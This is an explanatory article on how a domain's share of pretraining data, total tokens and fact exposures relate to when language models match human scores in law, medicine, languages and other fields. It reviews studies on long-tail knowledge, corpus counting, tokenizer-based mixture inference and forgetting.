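# How a domain's share of pretraining data shapes when language models reach human level in it

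## What the question is and what "human level" means

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the public web, adjusting it until its predictions improve. The web covers some subjects much more than others. English prose and the programming language Python fill millions of pages, while the service procedure for an uncommon machine may fill a few dozen. This unevenness probably affects what models know. It is harder to say how much it does, and whether it determined the order in which models caught up with people in different fields.

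At first glance, language models seemed to catch up with humans suddenly, reaching human level in law, medicine and many languages at about the same time, and in coding a few releases later. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) claimed "human-level performance" for a single model on most of a long list of professional and academic exams. On machine-translated versions of a 57-subject test, the model beat the best earlier English-language score in 24 of 26 languages.

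The same generation of models performed unevenly, and did poorly on rare languages and obscure facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) showed that accuracy on a fact rises and falls with the number of relevant training documents. The "long tail" is the many facts, topics and languages that each appear rarely in the training text. A survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), describes such failures as persistent even though larger models do better on average. Performance is also uneven within single professions. On Poland's specialist medical exams, according to *Polish-English medical knowledge transfer* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored above every human candidate in thoracic surgery but below every human candidate in audiology and phoniatrics, the field of hearing and voice disorders.

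### How a model learns from text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software splits the text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. The model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its predictions, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. A model's size usually means its number of parameters.

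Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which developers score the model's own attempts and train it to produce more like the good ones. In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 scored equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, which suggests that its exam knowledge came mostly from pretraining. Developers have since begun training models at length to reason through problems, so the finding may not carry over to current systems.

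Pretraining lowers a model's loss. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it before seeing it, and the overall loss is the average over all the text. Averaging favours common material. Suppose that knowing how English forms plurals helps with one token in 1,000, that knowing the dose of some veterinary drug helps with one token in 10 million, and that each improves the prediction by the same amount whenever it applies. Learning the plurals then lowers the average loss 10,000 times as much as learning the dose. The model also gets 10,000 times as many corrections on plurals, because they come up that much more often.

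Real training text is about as lopsided as this suggests. According to *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025), roughly 2,500 frequent words account for 71% of the loss in the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, a family of language models, and 72.5% in the 7-billion-parameter version.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned the intuition into a theory. They suppose that knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, called quanta, and that a model learns first the chunks it needs most often to predict text. They number the chunks from most to least used and assume that the probability that a token needs chunk $k$ follows a power law, $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. A model that has learned the first $n$ chunks still incurs extra loss on tokens that need later ones. The share of such tokens is proportional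 to $n^{-\alpha}$, so the total loss declines smoothly even though the model learns each chunk all at once. Researchers do observe a smooth power-law decline in loss as models grow.

That derivation assumes the order of learning, and Michaud and colleagues call their check of it on real language models tentative. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training. A model can also pick up a simpler substitute for a skill before the skill itself. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tested models on which of two things ranks higher on some scale. During training, the models relied for a while on which name was more frequent in the text, and they learned the correct comparison only where examples of the task were dense enough.

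### Data share, total tokens and exposures

"How much data a domain has" can mean at least three things. *Data share*, which papers also call the mixing ratio, is the fraction of training tokens that comes from the domain after the developer has decided which sources to sample more heavily. *Total tokens* is the amount of the domain's text used to train the model. *Exposures* is the number of times a particular fact or procedure appears during training.

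The three can move in different directions. Here are two invented training runs by the same developer, a few years apart:

| | Earlier run | Later run |
|---|---|---|
| All training tokens | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Veterinary tokens | 1 billion | 5 billion |
| Veterinary data share | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Exposures: dogs need rabies vaccination | 20,000 | 90,000 |
| Exposures: the dose of one drug for ferrets | 40 | 25 |

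Between the runs, veterinary text grew fivefold and its share halved. Mentions of the ferret dose fell in number, perhaps because the developer filtered out the hobbyist forum that contained most of them. Someone who looked only at the share would expect the later model to be worse at veterinary medicine, while the total alone would suggest it is better. The last row is the one that matters to a ferret owner. The domain's figures are also a poor guide to any one fact in it, since the rabies fact has 500 times the exposures of the ferret dose in the earlier run.

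Repeating text can raise all three measures without adding new facts. If the developer of the later run trained on the veterinary text four times instead of once, total veterinary tokens would rise to 20 billion, the share to about 0.2% and the ferret exposures to 100. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses a version of the quanta theory in which repeated passes over the same text create no new rare skills.

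Outsiders rarely see these numbers for a leading model (OpenAI withheld all details of how it built GPT-4's dataset). Even with the full text, exposures are hard to count because a fact can be worded in many ways. *LMEnt* (2025), which traces models' knowledge back to their pretraining text, lists the usual proxies: the number of documents that mention an entity, the number of times two terms occur together, and the number of matching word sequences. Exposures affect the odds that a model learns a fact but don't determine whether it does. *LMEnt* also found that models forgot some facts that appeared more than 1,000 times and learned some that appeared ten times or fewer.

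### Which humans, on which test

Human level means a stated human score on a stated test. The crossing date is the release date of the first model to reach that score. Neither term means much without a specific score, because the choice of score can move the date by years.

Law school exams are a good example. In January 2023, four University of Minnesota professors reported that they had ChatGPT answer four of their exams and graded its answers blind. It averaged a C+ and earned a low pass in every course, according to TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Gets C Plus Grade On Four Minnesota Law School Exams* (2023). The students averaged a B+, and ABA Journal's *Can a chatbot earn a JD?* put ChatGPT at or near the bottom of the class. If human level means a passing grade, the crossing date is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

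Models reached the level of the average student much later. Professors at the University of Maryland found that GPT-4-turbo, a model from late 2023, would have earned grades from B+ down to D on their exams. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reported that in spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 got three A+s and nothing below a B. If Maryland's average is similar to Minnesota's, models reached this level in April 2025, when o3 was released, or somewhat earlier if an ungraded model released in between would have reached it.

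Now raise the bar to the best student in every course. The Maryland professors repeated the experiment in spring 2026 with GPT-5.5, which got two A+s but also a B+, and they judged the result "far short of superhuman" in TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). By that standard models had not crossed at all. (Two schools and a handful of exams make for a noisy record, as the professors themselves say.)

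Progress was faster in medicine. *AgentClinic* (2024) reports that the best model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, rose from 38.1% in September 2021 to 90.2% in November 2023. The pass mark is 60% and the usual expert score is 87%, so models exceeded both within 26 months. If we dated human level in medicine by the pass mark and in law by the top student, the two fields would appear years apart, and much of that gap would come from using different thresholds.

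Whether a model counts as human level also depends on the choice of test, even within one profession. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that Qwen 3.7 Plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 94.7% on MedQA, above the experts' 87%. On MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions, it scored 83.8%, below the experts' 90%.

Whether a model has reached human level also depends on which humans it is compared with. The headline comparison put GPT-4's bar exam score near the 90th percentile. A reanalysis by Martinez, which *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) recounts, put it at the 68th among people who sat the exam in July and the 45th among qualified attorneys. Scores also vary between groups of experts. For GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* lists scores of 81.2%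 and 69.7% for two different groups of recruited specialists in the relevant field, so a model at 75% would be above one group and below the other.

Researchers have proposed different standards for "human level". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing models with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and work under the same conditions as the model. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult". Another scheme, restated in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), uses the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring models against the world's whole population.

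The general population is a poor basis for comparing domains because most people know almost nothing about a specialised field. Highly educated people from other fields scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Almost any model would count as human level against a bar that low, so models might appear to master the most obscure domains first. A fair comparison needs to measure models against practitioners of each domain, at the same rank within their own profession.

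A crossing date records when a model reached a human score, which doesn't imply that the model has human competence or could do the job. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) tested 12 model configurations on Spain's 2026 entry exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best configuration reached 94.8%, but the questions that were hard for models overlapped only moderately with those that were hard for people, with a rank correlation of 0.40.

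### Two hypotheses

One explanation of the pattern is general ability, meaning that models improve at more or less everything together because what they learn in one domain helps in others (researchers call this transfer). The Rosetta Stone framework, a method from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers for placing models and tests on one scale, assumes a common capability factor. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed groups of humans on the same scale. The lab later moved to four factors in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), because most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on PhD-level science, while many models do the reverse. Using four factors is still consistent with a looser form of the hypothesis, in which performance rises together across domains that call for the same kind of ability.

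If general ability determines when models reach human level, they should reach it in different domains within a few releases, once the thresholds are comparable. Any remaining differences in timing should depend on how difficult the tests are and very little on the amount of training text. A domain with hardly any text should improve as models improve in other domains, even if no one adds more text to it.

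The rival explanation is that the timing depends on a domain's share of the pretraining data. Models learn common skills before rare ones in pretraining, and this explanation extends that pattern to whole domains, so models should reach human level first in the domains with the most text. Ranking domains by data share should then roughly match ranking them by the date models reach human level, with long lags for the domains with the least text. Adding text to a domain with little of it should bring its date forward, even if the model gets no better at anything else.

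Both explanations are consistent with larger models beating smaller ones in nearly every domain. Both are also consistent with models doing better in law than in some obscure trade, since well-documented domains probably also attract more post-training and more paying customers. Neither observation therefore helps us choose between the explanations. We can learn more by comparing domains that are about equally hard for people but have very different amounts of text, and from experiments that change a domain's share of the data while holding the rest of the training fixed.

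Release dates are only a rough guide to when domains reach human level, because a new model can score far higher than the one before it. *Assessment of Resident and AI Chatbot Performance* compared two successive OpenAI models with 321 residents on a University of Toronto family medicine test. The residents averaged 56.9%, and the best of them scored 72.2%. GPT-3.5 scored 57.4% and GPT-4 scored 82.4%, so scores rose from about the resident average to above the best resident in one step between models. If several domains reached human level one after another within a step that large, they would all appear to reach it on the same release date. Similar dates among well-documented fields are therefore compatible with data share either affecting the timing or having no effect. The domains most likely to distinguish these hypotheses are those with so little text that a lag would last several releases.

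## How much training text each domain gets

To find the domains with too little text to keep pace, researchers need to know how much text each domain has. They can count it when a model's training text is public. For the leading commercial models, they have to infer the amounts or assume that the secret text resembles public training text.

### Counting text in open collections

Most of the public text comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly copies part of the web. The crawl it released in October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages. Each page has an address but no subject label, so pages are easiest to count by website. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) includes such counts in its survey of ten collections. In C4, a cleaned English collection built from Common Crawl, no website supplied as much as 0.05% of the text. In RedPajama, a public imitation of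 the training set for Meta's LLaMA model, one repository of scientific papers supplied more than 12%. These counts can reveal a dominant source, but they don't show how much text concerns law or medicine, since a newspaper covers both.

Another method is to search for exact phrases. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, indexed four collections totalling 5 trillion tokens. Their index is a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. All the entries for "rabies vaccine" are next to one another, so the program can count them by finding the first and last. A count over RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds. The index takes up 7 bytes per token, 3.5 times the size of the text itself. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a compressed index to cover whole Common Crawl crawls, but its searches take seconds.

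Entity linking catches some of the wordings that a phrase search misses. Software recognises the names in a document and matches each to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as one person. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* looked for text about Dante's birthplace by counting the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The researchers checked 300 of their matches by hand. A third contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the remaining 40% were irrelevant. Counts of this kind therefore overstate how often a model is exposed to a fact.

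Measuring how much text a whole domain gets requires a classifier. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text into 24 topics. They had a very large model label a sample of pages and trained a small one to imitate it, because running the large model on every page would have taken too much compute. The large model labelled 86% of the pages with confidence. On those pages, the small model chose the same topic 93.5% of the time overall and 87.1% of the time on its worst topic.

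Here are six of the topics, with their share of the cleaned crawl and their share after each of two popular quality filters. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that a model rates as educational. The DCLM filter keeps pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

| Topic | Cleaned crawl | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
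| Finance and business | 7.5% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Science and technology (with mathematics) | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Crime and law | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Industrial | 1.7% | 2.4% | 0.8% |

In the cleaned crawl, the largest of the 24 topics has only about seven times as much text as the smallest. This ratio understates how uneven the web is, because Wettig and colleagues merged rare subjects until every category had a reasonable amount of text. The "industrial" category, for example, combines manufacturing, mining, agriculture and utilities. The shares of mining alone and of narrower subjects, such as one type of drill, are unknown.

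A large share also doesn't mean that much of the text is expert writing. Wettig and colleagues sorted the same pages by format and found that personal blogs made up 22.9% of the text and product pages 11.5%, compared with 3.6% for tutorials and 2.7% for academic writing. Format was nearly independent of topic, so a good part of the text about health was probably written by people describing their own ailments or selling products such as vitamins.

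### The shares that are public

Language shares are better known than topic shares because software can detect a page's language. English was the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists 122 languages that each account for less than 0.1% of the pages in a 2026 crawl. The speaker total in that title is rough because Keenable had estimates for only seven of the languages. Common Crawl considers English overrepresented and has asked speakers of other languages to submit web addresses since December 2024.

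Developers tend to publish one or two figures about a model's mixture and leave out the rest. Meta gave a full list of sources for the original LLaMA in 2023, and *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reproduces it. For its successor Llama 3, *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) cites a single number for languages. OLMo 2 is unusually open, and *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) summarises its sources. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) could find a token total and a number of languages for Alibaba's Qwen3, but no shares. For the later Qwen3.8, it could not find even a total. *Motif 3* (2026) names the public datasets that supplied most of that model's text. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) gives the most exact figures, for a small Turkish model whose developers fixed the order of all the training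 text in advance.

| Text or model | What is known | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Websites, August 2026 | English 49.5%, Spanish 6.0%, German 5.9% | W3Techs |
| Common Crawl, 2026 | 122 languages with less than 0.1% of pages each | Keenable |
| LLaMA (2023) | Common Crawl 67%, C4 15%, code from GitHub 4.5%, Wikipedia 4.5%, books 4.5%, scientific papers 2.5%, Stack Exchange 2% | Hayase and colleagues |
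| Llama 3 (2024) | 8% of tokens not in English | Longpre and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 (2025) | Over 95% web text, under 0.1% Wikipedia | Gu and colleagues |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, shares unknown | *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* |
| Motif 3 (2026) | 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% from NVIDIA's public Nemotron datasets | *Motif 3* |
| MoganBert-TR (2026) | About 73% Turkish, 17% English, 10% code | *MoganBert-TR* |

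Almost all of these figures describe languages or sources, and none gives the share of medicine, law or any other profession. For example, a corpus that is "over 95% web text" could contain nearly any amount of veterinary writing.

### Why the crawl share is not the trained share

Developers change web text a great deal before training on it, so a domain's share of the web is not a good enough guide to its share of the training data. Wettig and colleagues started from 1.6 trillion tokens and had 200 billion left after basic cleaning and deduplication. Quality filters then shift the balance between domains, even though they score pages one at a time and have no target for any topic. Health has about twice as much text as crime and law in the cleaned crawl, and 6.5 times as much after the FineWeb-Edu filter. Anyone who ranks professions by data share therefore needs to know which filter the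 developer used.

Duplicates affect these shares because some text is copied far more than other text. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of RedPajama's documents were duplicates, as were more than 60% of those in The Pile, another public collection. The duplication in The Pile was largely deliberate, since its creators had included some sources several times to give them more weight. Such upweighting is common. Developers can also reduce a subject's weight, as Llama 3's did when they used classifiers to cut back web subjects they considered overrepresented. The mixture may also change during training. *Motif 3* describes a schedule that changes the sampling as training proceeds, so a single percentage for that model would be an average over the whole run.

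A developer who wants a larger share for a small domain soon runs out of new text and has to repeat the old. Longpre and colleagues ran hundreds of training experiments across languages and fitted a formula for what the repeats are worth. If a language has $U$ unique tokens and the model trains on $D$ tokens of it, with $D$ larger than $U$, the effective amount of data is

$$U\left[1+\frac{1-e^{-\lambda(D/U-1)}}{\lambda}\right]$$

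where $\lambda$ is a constant that they estimate from the experiments. Each extra pass adds less than the one before, and the total can never exceed $U(1+1/\lambda)$, however long training lasts. In the collection they used, Hindi and Swahili each have less than 0.3% as much text as English, and both showed diminishing returns after many passes. Two languages with the same trained share can thus differ greatly in how much a model could learn from them.

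The shares change even in the last technical step before training, when software packs documents into sequences of fixed length and may discard what doesn't fit. In the experiments in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), packing discarded between 30% and 44% of the text, and some languages lost more than others. Depending on the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), Chinese's share was as much as 38% larger than the developers had set, and Tamil's as much as 41% smaller.

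### Inferring the mixture of a closed model

Companies that keep their training text secret often publish their tokenizers, so that customers can estimate what a query will cost. Hayase and colleagues found a way to infer from a tokenizer what kinds of text it was trained on.

A developer builds a tokenizer by running a program over a sample of text. The program starts with single bytes, which in English are single characters, and finds the pair that most often occurs side by side. It merges that pair into a new token and repeats the process until the vocabulary is as large as the developer wants. The published tokenizer lists the merges in order, so it records which pair was most frequent at every step. Different kinds of text have different frequent pairs. The 52nd merge for GPT-4o joined a semicolon to a line break, a combination that is common in code and rare in prose.

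To turn the list into percentages, Hayase and colleagues collected reference text for each category, such as a language or computer code. They applied the merges to it one by one, counting all the pairs at each step. Let $\alpha_i$ be the unknown share of category $i$, and $c_{i,p}$ the frequency of pair $p$ in that category's reference text at some step. If the tokenizer merged pair $m$ next, then $m$ must have been at least as frequent as every other pair $p$ in the whole mixture:

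$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,m} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,p}$$

Suppose a tokenizer's sample contained only English and Python (the numbers here are invented). At one step, pair A occurs 30 times per million characters in English and 10 times in Python, while pair B occurs 10 times in English and 50 times in Python. If the tokenizer merged B, English made up at most two thirds of the sample. At a later step, it merged a pair with frequencies of 40 in English and 15 in Python ahead of one with 20 and 45, which requires at least 60% English. Together, these two merges put English's share between 60% and 67%, and a real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges. Because the reference text never matches the original sample exactly, some of the limits implied by the merges contradict one another, so the method picks the shares that violate them least in total.

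Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. The typical error works out at about 0.015 percentage points for mixtures of ten languages, and about 1.3 points for mixtures of five kinds of text (web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code), which share most of their vocabulary. When the reference text for the ten languages came from Wikipedia but the tokenizer was trained on text from the wider web, the error rose to about 1.7 points. An error of that size would hardly matter for French in a typical mixture, but for a language whose true share is 0.1%, it could be much larger than the share itself.

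Applied to commercial tokenizers, the method estimates that GPT-2's sample was 99% English and GPT-3.5's was 63% code. It estimates that GPT-4o's was 39% non-English text, with 68 languages each making up at least 0.1%. For the tokenizer of the first two generations of Anthropic's Claude, the estimated sample was 57.5% code and only 3.7% languages other than English.

These figures describe the sample used to build the tokenizer, which need not resemble the text used to train the model. Meta published the original LLaMA's training mixture, so the two can be compared. The tokenizer implies 23% books and 11% web pages, while the model's reported mixture was 4.5% books and 82% web text. Llama 3 shows a similar gap. Meta reused GPT-3.5's merges and added about 28,000 new ones, which imply 48.5% non-English text, six times the share in the model's training data. Meta presumably wanted a tokenizer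 that could handle many languages, regardless of the training mixture. So although GPT-3.5's 63% is good evidence that OpenAI cared about code, it doesn't reliably show how much code was in the model's training data.

The method also doesn't show how much text comes from individual professions. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) calls its output coarse-grained, and Hayase and colleagues did not try to separate legal English from medical English. Other methods look for evidence in the models themselves. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes one that works from the mix of text a model generates. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* uses the numbers that represent each token, which requires access to the model's parameters. Qwen's vocabulary contains 243 slots that no text can trigger, and these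 show what a token looks like after zero exposures. The study still had to assume six possible mixtures to turn that baseline into an estimate.

### Letting one collection stand in for another

When a model's training data is secret, researchers usually count text in a public collection and assume the secret data is similar. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* did this for GPT-3 by scaling up counts from OpenWebText, a small public collection, to the size of GPT-3's training set. It reports the results in an appendix because the estimates are uncertain.

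The same work offers the best evidence that the assumption is reasonable. For each of a large set of trivia questions, the researchers counted the relevant documents in five collections: C4, The Pile, OpenWebText, Wikipedia and the English part of ROOTS, the corpus assembled to train the model BLOOM. The rank correlations between pairs of collections ran from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that both collections ranked the questions in the same order. All the pairs below 0.94 involved Wikipedia, the only one of the five that is a single reference work. Different teams had gathered these collections by different methods, yet a fact that was common in one was nearly always common in the others. Collecting more web text would therefore do little to improve coverage of facts that are rare on the web.

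The correlation has a narrow scope. A ranking doesn't measure amounts, and the researchers dropped every question for which they found no relevant documents, so the correlation excludes facts that are missing from the training text altogether. Trivia questions also ask about things people write about for fun, and nobody has run the same comparison for maintenance procedures or drug doses. Differences in emphasis matter even between similar collections. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, found that four public collections contained nearly all the words used in a set of standard tests, but at different frequencies. In a comparison of three of these collections, the most accurate model on each of the eight tests was the one trained on the collection whose word frequencies were closest to that test's.

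No developer of a frontier model publishes its full training mixture, and many frontier models are probably also trained on licensed or private text that no public collection contains. Most claims about data share therefore rest on a proxy such as search counts, website statistics or a tokenizer. These proxies can establish that a model was trained on hundreds of times more English than Swahili, but not whether it was trained on more medical than legal text.

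## How often a fact appears and whether a model can recall it

Researchers can measure the effect of training text much more precisely for a single fact than for a whole profession. They count the documents about the fact in an open collection, ask a model trained on that collection a question about it, and check whether the count predicts a correct answer. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, and much of the later research builds on their results.

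### Accuracy rises with the number of documents

Kandpal and colleagues took their questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two large sets of factual questions with short answers. For each question, they counted the documents that contained both a name from the question and one from the accepted answers, such as Dante and Florence. Only about 60% of those documents were relevant, but counting irrelevant documents would normally weaken a link between count and accuracy and is unlikely to have created one.

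Counting documents by just one of the two names was less useful for predicting accuracy. The number of documents about Dante, or about Florence, did predict accuracy across all the questions, but only because famous names tend to appear together more often. Among questions whose two names shared fewer than five documents, the single-name counts did not predict accuracy. A model can train on thousands of pages about Dante without any of them connecting him with Florence.

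The models answered closed-book, without search or supplied documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had about 10 relevant documents in its pretraining data and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. Accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in documents. The same pattern held for smaller BLOOM models, for the GPT-Neo family, and for another question set, Natural Questions.

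### Deleting the documents

The correlation could have some other cause, so Kandpal and colleagues tested the effect of deleting relevant documents from the training text. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4. They then sorted TriviaQA questions into bands by number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), chose 100 questions from each band, and deleted every document relevant to those questions, which removed about 30% of C4. They trained a second model on what was left and compared the two on the chosen questions.

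The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many documents. On questions with few documents, the two models scored about the same, because the first model could hardly answer those either.

The comparison is flawed because the second model, with 30% less text, also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse at everything. Testing both models on questions whose documents were not removed would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training. The shorter training probably caused only a small part of it, since Kandpal and colleagues report that even a fivefold change in dataset size usually makes little difference to accuracy.

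The experiment is good evidence that models know common facts because the training text contains them. It provides less evidence about rare facts, because accuracy on those was already so low that it could hardly fall.

### Whether rare questions are simply harder

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models fail on rare facts because questions about them are harder. They measured human accuracy on Natural Questions, where five people had answered each question, by marking one person's answer against the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, while models were least accurate on them.

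But these people were looking for answers in a Wikipedia article, while the models had to remember them. Obscure subjects have shorter articles, and Kandpal and colleagues suggest that this made the answers easier to find. People answering from memory would surely do worse on obscure facts than on famous ones. The comparison is fairer when the models can also see the text, and GPT-Neo models given the right paragraph also did best on the rarest facts. So the rare questions aren't harder to understand or to answer from a text, but the human comparison can't show that rare facts are as easy to remember as common ones.

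Another way to control for difficulty is to compare questions of the same kind. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a test of 14,000 questions about 16 types of relationship, such as who directed a film or what someone does for a living. They used the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page as an easier substitute for counting documents. Within almost every type of relationship, models were more accurate on subjects with more page views.

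The main exceptions were questions whose answers models could guess. For example, a model can often guess a person's nationality from their name, and "red" is a decent guess for the colour of an unknown thing. Accuracy on questions about countries was high and hardly depended on popularity. A test with many guessable questions will therefore make models' recall of rare facts look better than it is.

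Models from 6 billion parameters to a version of GPT-3 scored between 15% and 19% on the 4,000 least popular subjects in PopQA. That GPT-3 model scored 35% on the whole test. The larger models' advantage came mostly from popular subjects.

### How exposures add up and fade

The deletion experiment removed common facts. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues instead added facts, to see how a model learns one that is new to it. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed training partly trained OLMo models and mixed the passages into the usual training text. Some passages appeared once, some ten times in identical form, and some in ten different wordings, with 100 training steps between appearances.

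At each training step, the researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to the correct ending of sentences based on the passage. Some sentences came straight from the passage, others paraphrased it, and the hardest required the model to combine several of the passage's statements. The probability jumped after each exposure to the passage, then declined as training continued on other text. With repeated exposures, the gains accumulated faster than they faded.

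The losses followed a regular pattern. Let $R(t)$ be the fraction of the total gain that remains $t$ steps after the peak that follows the last exposure. Then

$$R(t_2)-R(t_1)\approx -a\,\log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

where $a$ measures how quickly the model forgets. For the 7-billion-parameter model, $a$ was between 0.14 and 0.26, so the model lost 14% to 26% of the original gain each time the interval grew tenfold. It lost as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

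If this line continues downward, the whole gain eventually disappears. Chang and colleagues estimate that the larger model would lose it after about 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the stage of training and the type of sentence. They infer a "learnability threshold", a maximum gap between exposures to a fact. When the gaps are longer, each gain fades before the next exposure, and the model never learns the fact however long it trains.

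On this account, a fact's share of the text matters more than its number of exposures. The invented ferret dose from the first section appeared 40 times in a run of 1 trillion tokens and 25 times in a run of 10 trillion. If those appearances were evenly spaced, the dose came up once every 25 billion tokens in the earlier run and once every 400 billion in the later one. With a threshold of 100 billion tokens between appearances, the earlier model could learn the dose and the later one couldn't. More training on the same mixture wouldn't help, because the gaps would stay the same length.

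The least certain claim is that models can't learn facts that appear below some threshold frequency. The researchers continued training for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure, so the point at which everything is lost is far beyond what they observed. They also measured probabilities and didn't test whether the model could give the fact as an answer. The rise and fall in probability after each exposure is much better established.

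Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases at first, but those gains faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two groups were at a similar level. Counting every copy of a page as a full exposure would therefore overstate the value of the copies. A model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each exposure than one that had trained on about 170 billion, so extra general knowledge didn't help the model learn an unrelated new fact faster. If that holds more widely, it counts against the idea that general ability can make up for missing text, at least where a domain depends on isolated facts.

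### Why a distinctive fact needs fewer exposures

Some facts are easy to learn from a handful of documents, and others remain difficult with millions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, give examples from their own training text:

| Question and expected answer | Paragraphs with the subject | Paragraphs that also contain the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of Csepel SC: Budapest | 398 | 172 (43%) | 65.5% |
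| Citizenship of Liis Lemsalu: Estonia | 307 | 160 (52%) | 57.0% |
| Location of Paris: Europe | 20.9 million | 3.8 million (18%) | 4.3% |
| Capital of Ohio: Columbus | 11.9 million | 1.2 million (10%) | 19.3% |

Csepel SC, a Hungarian sports club, rarely appears in pretraining data, but when it does, Budapest is often in the same paragraph. Paris appears very often and in connection with many subjects. Paris is a slightly unfair example, though, because a model that places it in France is right but gets no credit, so Ohio is a better one.

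Jiang and colleagues turned this into a predictor called size-dependent mutual information, or SMI. Let $P(s)$ be the share of documents that contain the subject, $P(o)$ the share that contain the answer, and $P(s,o)$ the share that contain both. The first step is

$$I(s,o)=P(s,o)\,\log_2\frac{P(s,o)}{P(s)\,P(o)}$$

The factor in front makes $I$ larger for facts that appear often. The fraction is how often the two names appear together, divided by how often they would do so by chance. Suppose two pairs of names each appear together in 10% of documents (far more than any real pair would). If the names in the first pair never appear apart, $I$ is about 0.33. If one name in the second pair appears in 20% of documents and the other in 40%, $I$ is only about 0.03.

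Next, the researchers take the logarithm of $I$ and rescale it to run from 0 to 1, which gives a score they call $MI$. Finally, they adjust for the number of parameters, $\Phi$:

$$SMI=MI^{\,1+1/\log_2\Phi}$$

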